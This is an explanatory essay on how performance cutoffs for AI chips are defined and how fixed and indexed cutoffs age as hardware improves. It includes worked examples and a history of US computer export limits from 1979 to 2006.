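# Fixed and Automatically Indexed Performance Cutoffs for AI Chips

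## How a chip performance cutoff works and how faster hardware changes what it covers

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, which draw the images in video games. NVIDIA, the American company that designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025, still makes both kinds. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by then. The biggest AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of them at once.

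The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Lawmakers and researchers have also proposed giving AI chips governance features, which are functions in a chip or its software that help check or limit where and how someone uses it. Location verification is a common example. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded query and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. Smuggling explains much of the interest in these features. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chip of 2022.

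Export restrictions and requirements for governance features both have to define which chips they cover. No physical boundary separates AI chips from other processors, since phones, cars and games consoles also contain circuits that do the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. A list of product names would fail as soon as a manufacturer sold the same chip under a new name. Regulators therefore choose a measure of performance and set a cutoff, which is the level at or above which the rule applies to a chip.

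Because hardware improves every year, a fixed cutoff that separates exceptional chips from ordinary ones today will no longer do so in three years. Once we choose a measure of performance, we can calculate how quickly this happens.

### Total processing performance and performance density

US export law measures chip speed by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in category 3A090, the entry in the US export control list that defines advanced AI chips.

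Manufacturers state a chip's speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. By convention, one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. *How Is AI Performance (TOPS) Calculated on Genio Platform?*, a note from the chip designer MediaTek to its customers, gives the example of 1,024 multiply-and-add units running at 500 million cycles per second, which perform 1,024 × 2 × 500,000,000 operations per second, or about 1 TOPS.

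TPP multiplies that speed by the bit length of the numbers in the operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

If the MediaTek circuit works on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is about 8. TPP multiplies speed by bit length because a chip can usually process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, though each carries less detail. Qualcomm (2025) reports that converting a trained model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles its speed. The multiplication prevents a manufacturer from doubling a chip's rating by quoting a shorter format. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000 in either format.

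Under the US definition, if a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. TPP must be calculated from the chip's "dense" speed, which is its speed when it processes every number. Many chips can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, and manufacturers tend to advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which is often twice as high.

*How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, a guide by GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, repeats NVIDIA's figure of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for the B200, NVIDIA's flagship of 2024. Multiplying that by 4 gives a TPP of 36,000.

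NVIDIA's newest generation is Rubin, announced for the second half of 2026. The specifications that Wccftech, a hardware news site, reprinted from the company show 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training. Both come to a TPP of 140,000. (NVIDIA also gives a higher 4-bit figure for inference, the running of a finished model, which causes trouble further on.)

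NVIDIA advertises the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is its sparse speed. Its dense speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, which gives a TPP of 6,704.

| Chip | Type and year | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Share of Rubin's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centre, 2022 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 11.3% |
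| B200 | Data centre, 2024 | 9,000 × 4 | 36,000 | 25.7% |
| Rubin | Data centre, 2026 | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming, 2025 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 4.8% |

The gaming card already lies above 4,800 TPP, the line that US export rules adopted in 2023.

The second US measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with "non-planar" transistors, the raised kind that all advanced factories now produce. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The RTX 5090 measures about 750, which gives 8.9. The density measure keeps chipmakers from avoiding a TPP cutoff by splitting a design into smaller chips. If NVIDIA cut the H100 design into four, each chip would have a TPP of only 3,958, and a buyer could wire the four back together, but each would still have a density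 of 19.4.

### Two ways for a cutoff to go wrong

A cutoff can cover chips that do not matter to the rule's purpose (over-coverage) or miss chips that do (under-coverage). Any single cutoff will involve some of both. Raising it reduces over-coverage but increases under-coverage, and lowering it does the opposite.

Over-coverage costs money and erodes goodwill. A manufacturer of gaming cards would have to build location verification into a product that hobbyists buy, or apply for licences to sell it abroad. Even chips far below the cutoff involve some cost, because somebody has to establish that they are below it. On Intel's customer forum, a user called Ioan1 asked for the figures needed to decide whether category 3A090 covers the i3-6100E, a modest general-purpose processor. In *AM6252*, Nakano asked Texas Instruments a similar question about a small embedded processor. AMD (2026) publishes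 a document of export figures for its server processors, based on a separate legal formula called adjusted peak performance. None of this is very expensive per chip, but a lower cutoff means more products are close enough to it to need a careful answer.

Under-coverage defeats the rule's purpose because a buyer who cannot get the best chips can buy more of the next best. About nine H100s have the same total TPP as one Rubin. In Epoch AI's comparison of 24 chips, NVIDIA's GB300, an upgraded relative of the B200, provided 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar as the H100 in the last quarter of 2025. A buyer limited to H100s would therefore have paid a little over twice as much for the same nominal computing power, before electricity and networking. That extra cost is significant, but it would hardly stop a state or a large company.

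Which chips a cutoff should cover depends on the rule's purpose, and much of the disagreement about cutoffs stems from different views of that purpose. If the concern is that a certain quantity of computing makes something dangerous possible, a fixed cutoff fits, because an H100 is as dangerous in 2030 as it was in 2022, or more so if better algorithms let people do more with it. The arrival of faster chips is then no reason to stop covering it. If the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, a cutoff that rises with the hardware fits better, because a chip's importance depends on its speed relative to the best chips and declines as they get faster. Governance features complicate the choice because they are partly meant to deter smuggling, and smugglers keep dealing in any chip that has a market.

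### Four devices for a moving target

Legislators have four basic ways of dealing with a cutoff that time will wear down.

A fixed cutoff is a number that stays the same until someone changes it. Manufacturers know exactly which chips it covers, but as ordinary products get faster, it covers more products that it was not meant to cover.

An indexed cutoff is a number that a stated formula recalculates from some measure of current hardware. It can be frontier-pegged, which means it is set at a share of the frontier (the performance of the best chips on sale at the time). It can also be rival-pegged, which means it is calculated from the best chip that a rival country can make in quantity. Indexing keeps ordinary products outside the cutoff's coverage and releases older high-end chips from it one generation after another.

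A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider the cutoff at set intervals but does not require them to change it. If they leave it unchanged, it covers the same chips as a fixed cutoff would.

A sunset clause makes the rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the rule have to get it renewed. If the legislature doesn't act, coverage ends for every chip at once, including both the H100 and the newest flagship.

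### The arithmetic

Let F(t) be the TPP of the best chip on sale t years from now. If the frontier doubles every d years and stands at F0 today, then

F(t) = F0 × 2^(t/d)

Consider a class of products, such as top gaming cards, that keeps pace with the frontier at a constant share k. Its performance after t years is k × F0 × 2^(t/d). It meets a fixed cutoff T when the two are equal. Dividing both sides by k × F0 and taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts how many doublings separate two numbers, gives the time until the whole class is covered:

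t = d × log2(T / (k × F0))

The indexed case runs the other way. Here the chip stands still and the cutoff moves. A frontier-pegged cutoff at share r of the frontier has the value r × F0 × 2^(t/d) after t years. A chip already on the market has a constant performance P, and the rising cutoff overtakes it after

t = d × log2(P / (r × F0))

For the best chip on sale today, P equals F0 and the formula simplifies to d × log2(1/r). A new flagship therefore stays covered for one doubling time if the cutoff is half of the frontier, and for two if it is a quarter. A cutoff pegged to a rival's chips uses the same full formula, but with the performance of the rival's best chip replacing F0 and the rival's doubling time replacing d.

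Epoch AI finds that the raw machine-learning performance of chips has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year since 2015. At that rate, the doubling time d is 1 / log2(1.6), or about 1.5 years.

Other measurements give different doubling times. The same group finds that TPP rose about 200 times between NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025, or 7.6 doublings at about 1.2 years each. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives a slower rate, but it tracks speed within a single number format and so leaves out the gains from new formats. In the table above, TPP rose 8.8 times in the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, a doubling every 1.3 years. A doubling time of 1.5 years is a reasonable middle value.

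Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the group's data, reports faster growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter, which doubles about every nine months. This rate is easy to misuse because the total grows partly as factories produce more chips. A cutoff applies to each chip separately, so the number sold doesn't affect when a product crosses it.

### A worked example

Suppose Rubin is the frontier at the end of 2026, so that F0 is 140,000, and d is 1.5 years. If a government sets the cutoff at 14,000 TPP, one tenth of the frontier, the rule initially covers the H100, the B200 and Rubin but not the RTX 5090, which is probably what its drafters would want.

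If the cutoff is fixed at 14,000, the data-centre chips stay covered permanently. The top gaming cards, at 6,704 or 4.8% of the frontier, reach the cutoff when their performance has grown by a factor of 2.09, which is 1.06 doublings. At 1.5 years per doubling, that takes 1.6 years, until around the middle of 2028.

If 14,000 is instead the starting value of a cutoff pegged to the frontier, gaming cards never reach it as long as their performance stays the same share of the frontier's. But the H100 starts only 13% above the cutoff, which overtakes it in 1.5 × log2(15,832 / 14,000) years, or about three months. The cutoff overtakes the B200 after two years and Rubin after five.

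Whether five years of coverage is long enough depends partly on how long developers keep using old chips. For leading designs since 2017, Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. If frontier chip performance doubles every 18 months, a cutoff that stopped covering a flagship after 3.9 years would be pegged at 2^(-3.9/1.5) of the frontier, or about 16%. A cutoff pegged at one tenth covers a flagship for roughly a year after developers have typically stopped training the most advanced models on it. A cutoff pegged at one half would stop covering it after 18 months, while developers were still using it to train those models. These figures concern frontier training only, and old chips remain useful for running models long afterwards.

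The H100's TPP is 2.36 times that of the RTX 5090 gaming card, or 1.24 doublings. If gaming cards keep pace with the frontier, they will match the H100 in under two years. After that, no cutoff based on TPP alone, whether fixed or indexed, can cover the H100 and leave out new gaming cards. A rule meant to do both must add another test. That test could be based on how a chip connects to other chips, or it could be a data-centre exclusion, which leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

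The assumption that gaming cards keep pace with the frontier may not hold. By the same calculation, from NVIDIA's published dense speeds, the RTX 3090 of 2020 has a TPP of about 2,270 and the RTX 4090 of 2022 about 5,290. TPP more than doubled between those two cards, then rose by only 27% to the RTX 5090. Over a little more than four years, it doubled about every 2.8 years, far slower than the frontier. If TPP doubles every 2.8 years instead of every 1.5, the gaming class reaches 14,000 TPP after three years and matches the H100 after three and a half. Three cards are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the simple formula exaggerates how quickly a fixed cutoff comes to cover consumer products, at least for gaming cards in recent years.

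The smooth curve is also misleading because hardware improves in steps. In Epoch AI's data, TPP per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year, but it was nearly flat from early 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An index tied to the single best chip would have similar jumps. A cutoff set at a quarter of the best chip's TPP would have been 9,000 when the B200 was the best chip and would be 35,000 with Rubin. The H100 would no longer be covered, and the B200 would exceed the cutoff by less than 3%. NVIDIA's release schedule would in effect set the cutoff for the whole industry, and each new flagship would free the company's older chips from the rule. Averaging over several years can soften the jumps, but an average of past chips lags behind the current frontier, which lowers the cutoff just as a delay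 in applying it would.

### What stability costs

Chip designs take years, and manufacturers want to know the rules before they commit to one. Lead time (the period between when a cutoff is announced and when it takes effect) can give them that certainty, as can a promise not to change the number for a while, but both make the cutoff less effective at covering the chips it is meant to cover.

Suppose that officials measure the frontier today, announce a cutoff at share r of it, and apply that number L years later. By then the frontier has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d), so the cutoff's effective share is only

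r × 2^(-L/d)

With d at 1.5 years, one year of notice multiplies the cutoff's share of the frontier by 0.63. The cutoff of 14,000, one tenth of the frontier on announcement, is 6.3% of the frontier when it takes effect. After two years of notice it would be 4.0%, below the 4.8% at which the gaming class sits in the constant-share example, so the rule would cover new gaming cards from its first day. Notice therefore widens coverage, even though manufacturers are usually the ones who ask for it. Officials who grant notice and want to keep the coverage they intended must announce a higher cutoff, based on a forecast of the frontier at the date of effect, which may be wrong.

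Leaving a cutoff unchanged has the same effect. Over R years, it falls relative to the frontier by a factor of 2^(R/d), which is 1.6 after one year, 4 after three, and 10 after five. The cutoff of 14,000, which began at a tenth of the frontier, is at a fortieth after three years and about a hundredth after five. A freeze, a period during which officials may not change the cutoff, sets a legal minimum for R. A scheduled review every three years limits the fall to a factor of four only if the reviewers act. A three-year sunset clause guarantees that the fall stops after three years, but it risks leaving no cutoff afterwards.

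The notice period and the wait between updates add up. If officials recalculate an index every year and apply it with one year's notice, each new cutoff takes effect at 6.3% of the frontier and falls to 4.0% before the next one replaces it. A gaming card at a steady 4.8% would be outside the rule for the first seven months of each cycle and inside it for the last five, which would make it hard for manufacturers to plan. To exempt gaming cards all year, the nominal share would have to be at least 4.8% × 2^(2/1.5), or about 12%, which is 16,900 TPP at today's frontier. That is above the H100, so in this example the index cannot both exempt gaming cards all year and cover the H100.

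### If the doubling time is wrong

The crossing times are all proportional to d, so an error in d changes them all by the same percentage. The effects of notice and delay are much more sensitive to d, because d is in an exponent. The table below repeats the example with a doubling time one year shorter and one year longer.

| Result, starting from a cutoff of 14,000 TPP | d = 0.5 years | d = 1.5 years | d = 2.5 years |
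|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming class reaches the fixed cutoff | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| H100 drops below the indexed cutoff | 0.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |
| B200 drops below the indexed cutoff | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Rubin drops below the indexed cutoff | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
| Effective share after one year's notice | 2.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Fall against the frontier after three years unchanged | 64 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |

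A fixed cutoff that officials revisit every three years is tolerable when growth is slow. If performance doubles every six months, that cutoff is close to meaningless by the time of the review, and an indexed cutoff would stop covering even the newest flagship in well under two years. Under an index, gaming-class chips stay outside the rule whatever d turns out to be, so a wrong forecast of growth does not affect them. It does affect how long older chips stay under the rule, which varies fivefold across the table.

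None of the estimates of TPP growth comes near half a year, but that value is less extreme if regulators measure something other than TPP.

### Which frontier?

TPP rates a chip by its theoretical maximum arithmetic speed. That may not be the right measure of which chip is "best", and the choice of measure affects how an indexed cutoff works in practice.

Number formats cause the first difficulty. Tom's Hardware reports two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference and 35,000 for training. Multiplying each by 4 bits gives a TPP of 200,000 for inference and 140,000 for training. A cutoff at one tenth of the frontier would therefore be either 20,000 or 14,000, and the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, would be covered only under the lower one.

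Other formats widen the range. By the same specifications, a rack of 72 Rubin chips performs only 18,000 trillion 8-bit *integer* operations per second. That is 250 trillion per chip, for a TPP of 2,000, which would make Rubin an eighth as fast as the H100. The US rule avoids this problem by counting the highest result, but that result may belong to a format that few people use. The choice of format also affected an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink America's lead in computing power over China to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not speed up.

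Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is harder to account for in a performance cutoff. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all of the model's active parameters from memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, estimates that with few users the chip performs one or two operations per byte it reads, although it is designed to perform two to three hundred. Most of the arithmetic capacity that TPP counts therefore goes unused when there are few users.

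TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, so a TPP cutoff treats the H100 and H200 as identical because they have the same arithmetic speed. IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. Its bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. In NVIDIA's own tests, which GMI Cloud cites, the H200 ran a common language model up to 1.9 times faster.

*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes replacing raw speed with a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, on this index, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) also finds a gap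 in total capacity, with agentic inference capacity growing 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claims that Rubin can do up to 30 times more agentic work per megawatt than GB300. This is NVIDIA's measurement of its own product under favourable conditions, and it is per megawatt rather than per chip, but it points in the same direction as Li's findings.

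An index based on useful work would be closer to what regulators care about but much harder to write into law, because the result depends on the whole system and the task. In Li's index, a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon. Nexithon Technologies describes a November 2026 test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which a shared storage layer raised the output of the same eight chips by 3.7 times. In results published that month by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, a Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and about 800 for five. A regulator would have to choose one of these conditions and defend the choice. TPP has faults, but regulators can read it off a specification sheet before the first chip is sold.

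The growth rate also depends on the choice of measure. The GB300 came about three years after the H100. Its 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high, which implies a doubling every 2.3 years, while its agentic capacity is 25 times as high, which implies a doubling about every eight months. Two defensible measures of the same pair of chips therefore span most of the range in the table above. With the GB300 as the frontier, the H100 is at 40% by 8-bit speed and 4% by agentic capacity, so a cutoff at one tenth of the frontier would still cover the H100 by the first measure but no longer cover it by the second.

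## US export limits on computers, 1979 to 2006

The United States set performance cutoffs for whole computers decades before it set any for AI chips. Its 1979 export law provided for indexing, scheduled reviews and expiry dates, which could have kept the cutoffs in line with advances in hardware, but officials raised them manually, usually after ordinary computers had reached them. In 2006 officials had to replace the measure of performance as well as the cutoff value.

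### Indexing, reviews and expiry dates in one law

*The Export Administration Act of 1979* gave the President power to restrict exports of civilian goods that could strengthen a hostile country's military. The Secretary of Commerce kept a list of goods that needed an export licence. Whether a computer needed one depended on its performance.

Section 5(g) of the amended Act, headed "Indexing", let the Secretary provide for annual increases in performance levels, so that goods would come off the list as they became obsolete. A product that fell below the new level came off by default and stayed on only if another department objected and the Secretary agreed. Current bills to reset the AI chip limit every year have a similar aim.

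However, Section 5(g) did not set the size of the annual increase or tie it to the frontier. It required the regulations to include only one criterion, the anticipated needs of the armed forces of "controlled countries", which were mainly communist states. Those needs do not necessarily grow with the speed of American computers. If a navy needs a certain amount of computing to design a quiet submarine, it needs the same amount after the frontier has doubled, so a Secretary who applied this criterion strictly might have left the level unchanged. The Secretary could also choose not to use the power at all.

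The review requirements were stricter. The Secretary had to review part of the list every quarter and every item at least once a year. Each quarterly review began with a public notice and allowed 30 days for comments. The Secretary then had another 30 days to decide on revisions, but could still decide that no revision was needed.

Congress provided that some less sensitive goods could come off the list if their reviews were late. These goods could go to China once the government had notified the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), a group of American allies that agreed on common export controls during the Cold War. If the Secretary had not reviewed such an item for a year, a licence applicant could complain. The Secretary then had 90 days to finish the review and submit a finding for publication, or the item came off the list immediately. The scheduled review therefore worked rather like a sunset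 clause, but only when somebody complained.

The Act also contained ordinary sunset clauses. A control that the United States maintained alone expired after six months. The government could renew it for six months at a time if it determined that the goods were not available abroad, or at most twice if it was still trying to persuade other countries to adopt the same control. Before each renewal, the President had to report the reasons to Congress. This clause did not apply to controls that the allies shared, including CoCom's controls on computers.

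Another clause in effect tied the cutoff to foreign supply, without a formula. If the Secretary found that controlled countries could get enough of a comparable product from outside the United States, the government could no longer require a licence for the US product or for similar products of equal or lower performance. The cutoff therefore could not fall below the performance of the best such product available abroad. The President could keep a control on national security grounds, but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries. If the foreign supply continued after six months, or eighteen with an extension, the licence requirement ended anyway.

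The whole Act was temporary too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010), it was originally due to expire in 1989. Congress could not agree on a reform and extended it for short periods. It lapsed in August 1994 for six years, and again in August 2001. During both lapses, presidents kept the regulations in force under a separate law on economic emergencies, so the expiry date neither ended the controls nor made Congress rewrite them. A sunset clause puts pressure on legislators only if the rule will lapse unless they act, and here the President could keep it in force.

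### A static limit and two proposals to replace it

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever used its indexing power for any product. It had apparently not done so for supercomputers by 1991. In the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), a subpanel advising a larger panel on export controls complained that the government still used a "static" limit of 100 million floating-point operations per second, the arithmetic that scientific programs mostly do. Experts expected desktop computers to exceed that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, which the subpanel thought no agency could manage.

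The subpanel wanted the limit to rise with computing technology. It pointed to a 1988 study, *Global Trends in Computer Technology*, which had proposed controlling only "the n percent most powerful" machines on generally accepted benchmark tests. Seymour Goodman, who later helped write the most influential study of computer limits, chaired both the subpanel and the group that wrote the 1988 study.

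An index of this kind depends on which machines count towards the total. One percent of 100,000 computers is 1,000 machines, but if cheap computers spread until there are 100 million, one percent is a million machines, and many of them will be fairly ordinary. The number of slow machines does not affect a cutoff pegged to the frontier.

The subpanel also proposed that controls on each product expire after a period based on its price. A computer costing $1 million or more might come off the list after ten years and one costing $4,000 or less after two, with a sliding scale between them. Government agencies could appeal a particular release. If the frontier doubles every 18 months, a top machine falls to about a hundredth of the frontier in ten years, so this schedule would have kept the most expensive computers controlled for much longer than most frontier-pegged cutoffs. The subpanel wanted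 no automatic release for the equipment that makes computer components, because factories use it for much longer.

It harshly criticised the foreign availability clause because officials had no satisfactory working definitions of terms such as "sufficient quantity", and each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns. A cutoff pegged to what rivals can make has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide when a rival can make a chip in sufficient quantity.

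### The MTOPS limits

During the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula called composite theoretical performance. Like TPP, this measure expressed what the hardware could do in theory. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warns that the MTOPS figure does not give a machine's actual performance on a particular task.

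In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration, the department's licensing office, told Congress in 1997 that many if not most personal computers exceeded that level. Leaders of both parties in Congress had urged the Clinton administration to reform the outdated standard. In February 1994 the administration raised the supercomputer definition to 1,500 MTOPS and the control level for most destinations to 500, but computers soon exceeded those levels too.

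In January 1996 the government replaced its single cutoff with four tiers of countries. Tier 1 was for close allies, which could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 covered countries of minor concern, such as South Korea and most of South America. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, where the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. Tier 4 was for countries under a virtual embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. Anyone who knew that a computer would be used in work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needed a licence, whatever the computer's speed.

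The table gives the level above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Announced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Rise in the Tier 3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | Merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 (all buyers) | 3.0 times |
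| January 2002 | Merged with Tier 1 | 190,000 (all buyers) | 2.2 times |

The reasons for raising the limits changed little. *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999) cited the rapid evolution of computer technology and officials' determination that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control. A Commerce Department press release on the same rule mentioned servers and workstations, which manufacturers sold by the millions every year. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) made the same argument about machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS for the increase announced in August 2000.

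That rule also ended the separate limit for military buyers in Tier 3. The government had set that limit because it believed a buyer could easily get or assemble a machine with four processors but not one with eight. By 2000, better processors, circuit boards and operating systems were on sale worldwide, and officials no longer believed the eight-processor machine was harder to get or assemble.

The last increase in the series, in 2002, seems to have been prompted by Intel's Itanium chip. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress, cites press coverage that made this link. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit.

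In effect, officials indexed the limit by hand to the speed of mass-market computers rather than the most advanced ones. This protected manufacturers of ordinary computers from the rule, but the amount of militarily useful computing power it released from control depended on how quickly mass-market computers improved.

The rises were also uneven. The civilian Tier 3 limit stayed at 7,000 from January 1996 to August 1999. The bureau told Congress that chips doubled in speed every 18 months, which would have made them about five times as fast over those three and a half years, but the first revision less than doubled the limit. The limit then rose more than 15-fold in two and a half years. A manufacturer planning a product in 1998 could hardly have predicted either the small first increase or the large rise that followed.

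In 1999 the administration tried to make revisions more predictable by promising to review the limits every six months. In its August 1999 rule, the bureau said it expected the next review to set the Tier 2 level between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS. That review came in February 2000, a month later than the schedule announced in July 1999, and the new level was 33,000. The bureau then set a review for December 2000, and the President announced the result on January 10, 2001. After that the interval grew to a year, and the 190,000 limit set in 2002 was still in force in early 2006. The promise to review was a matter of policy, and a new administration took office ten days after the January 2001 announcement.

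Other governments disliked how quickly the United States changed its limits. When it relaxed its supercomputer controls in 1993, the United States proposed a cutoff of 2,000 MTOPS for machines covered by an agreement with Japan, the other main producer. Japan objected that the United States had decided alone, and went only to 1,500. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that replaced CoCom, raised its own reporting level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS in December 2000. After a later American relaxation, the European Union formally complained about the lack of consultation. Countries that share a cutoff can change it only as fast as they can agree, unless one of them acts alone.

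### The waiting period and the desktop computer

In November 1997 Congress put part of the system into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on the computers after delivery.

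The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether such computers were available abroad, what military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security. Moving a country out of Tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

The administration opposed the provision while Congress was considering it. In the same 1997 testimony, the bureau said that at least one company planned to sell 2,000-MTOPS laptops within a year, and that video game machines might reach the cutoff in a year or two.

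Ordinary desktop computers reached the cutoff in 1999. The best-known example was Apple's Power Mac G4, which went on sale that year. The rules then required a company selling such a machine to a civilian customer in India or Israel to file the form used for licence applications, wait for the government's answer and report the shipment afterwards. The company needed a licence to sell to a military customer there.

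On July 1, 1999, the President announced that the notice threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. He sent his report to Congress on July 26, and the change took effect on January 23, 2000. For almost seven months after the announcement, the government kept collecting notices about machines that officials had already decided were impossible to control. The administration could change the civilian licence limit on its own authority, and that limit rose in August 1999.

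Each new cutoff was almost out of date when it took effect, because the 180-day wait was as long as the interval between reviews. The 6,500 MTOPS cutoff took effect on January 23, 2000, and nine days later the administration announced that it would rise to 12,500. That level took effect on August 14, eleven days after the President had announced the next one, 28,000. By the time 28,000 took effect in February 2001, he had announced 85,000. The wait alone was fairly short, since computers become about 26% faster in 180 days if performance doubles every 18 months.

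The threshold for reporting a computer export to the government depended on the date of shipment. It was 6,500 MTOPS for exports from January 23, 2000, 12,500 from August 14, 2000, and 28,000 from February 26, 2001. Frequent revisions kept the threshold closer to the performance of computers on the market, but exporters had to keep track of three different reporting rules in just over a year.

Raising the cutoff did not clear the backlog of inspections created under earlier cutoffs. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 checks on exported computers were outstanding. Some concerned machines that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. Under a rule about governance features, someone would likewise have to decide whether a chip sold under an old cutoff keeps its obligations when the cutoff rises.

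In October 2000, Congress shortened the waiting period for new levels to 60 days. The 190,000 MTOPS limit, announced on January 2, 2002, took effect on March 5.

### The controllability test

The 1996 limits drew on a study that the Departments of Commerce and Defense had commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a test for whether a performance limit makes sense. It uses two numbers:

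- L, the performance of the fastest computers that the government cannot control, because they are too common, too easy to upgrade or available from other countries
- U, the lowest performance that an important military application needs

A useful limit has to lie between L and U, because a limit below L is unenforceable and a limit above U lets buyers have machines fast enough for the application. If L is higher than U, no limit can protect that application.

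L rises every year. The bureau put it at between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and at 7,000 in 1997. U stays much the same for a given application, unless programmers find a way to do the job with less computing. Each application therefore has a date after which export limits cannot protect it. The formula is the one that gives the time until gaming cards reach a fixed cutoff:

t = d × log2(U / L)

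With L at 7,000 MTOPS in mid-1997 and doubling every 1.5 years, after 2.7 years, in early 2000, export limits can no longer protect an application that needs 24,000 MTOPS. The date is 2001 for an application that needs 46,000 MTOPS and 2003 for one that needs 120,000.

McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce estimates of U from the 1995 study and its 1998 successor. The table compares some of these estimates with the Tier 3 limits for civilian buyers. From late 2000, those limits also applied to military buyers.

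| Application | MTOPS needed | First Tier 3 limit above the lowest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft design | 4,000–6,000 | 7,000 (1996) |
| Modelling the seabed in shallow water, for submarine design | 8,000–9,000 | 12,300 (1999) |
| Nuclear blast simulation | 10,457–21,125 | 12,300 (1999) |
| Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500–17,500 | 20,000 (2000) |
| Effects of blasts on underground structures | 20,000–22,000 | 28,000 (2000) |
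| Automatic target recognition | 24,000 or more | 28,000 (2000) |
| Three-dimensional shock physics for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | 85,000 (2001) |
| Signal processing for towed sonar arrays | More than 120,000 | 190,000 (2002) |

The limit passed the starting level of every application in the table in about six years. It passed each level close to the date the formula gives, except at the end, when it rose faster than the 18-month doubling. By the study's test, the 2002 limit on speed could no longer, by itself, keep any of these applications from a Tier 3 buyer.

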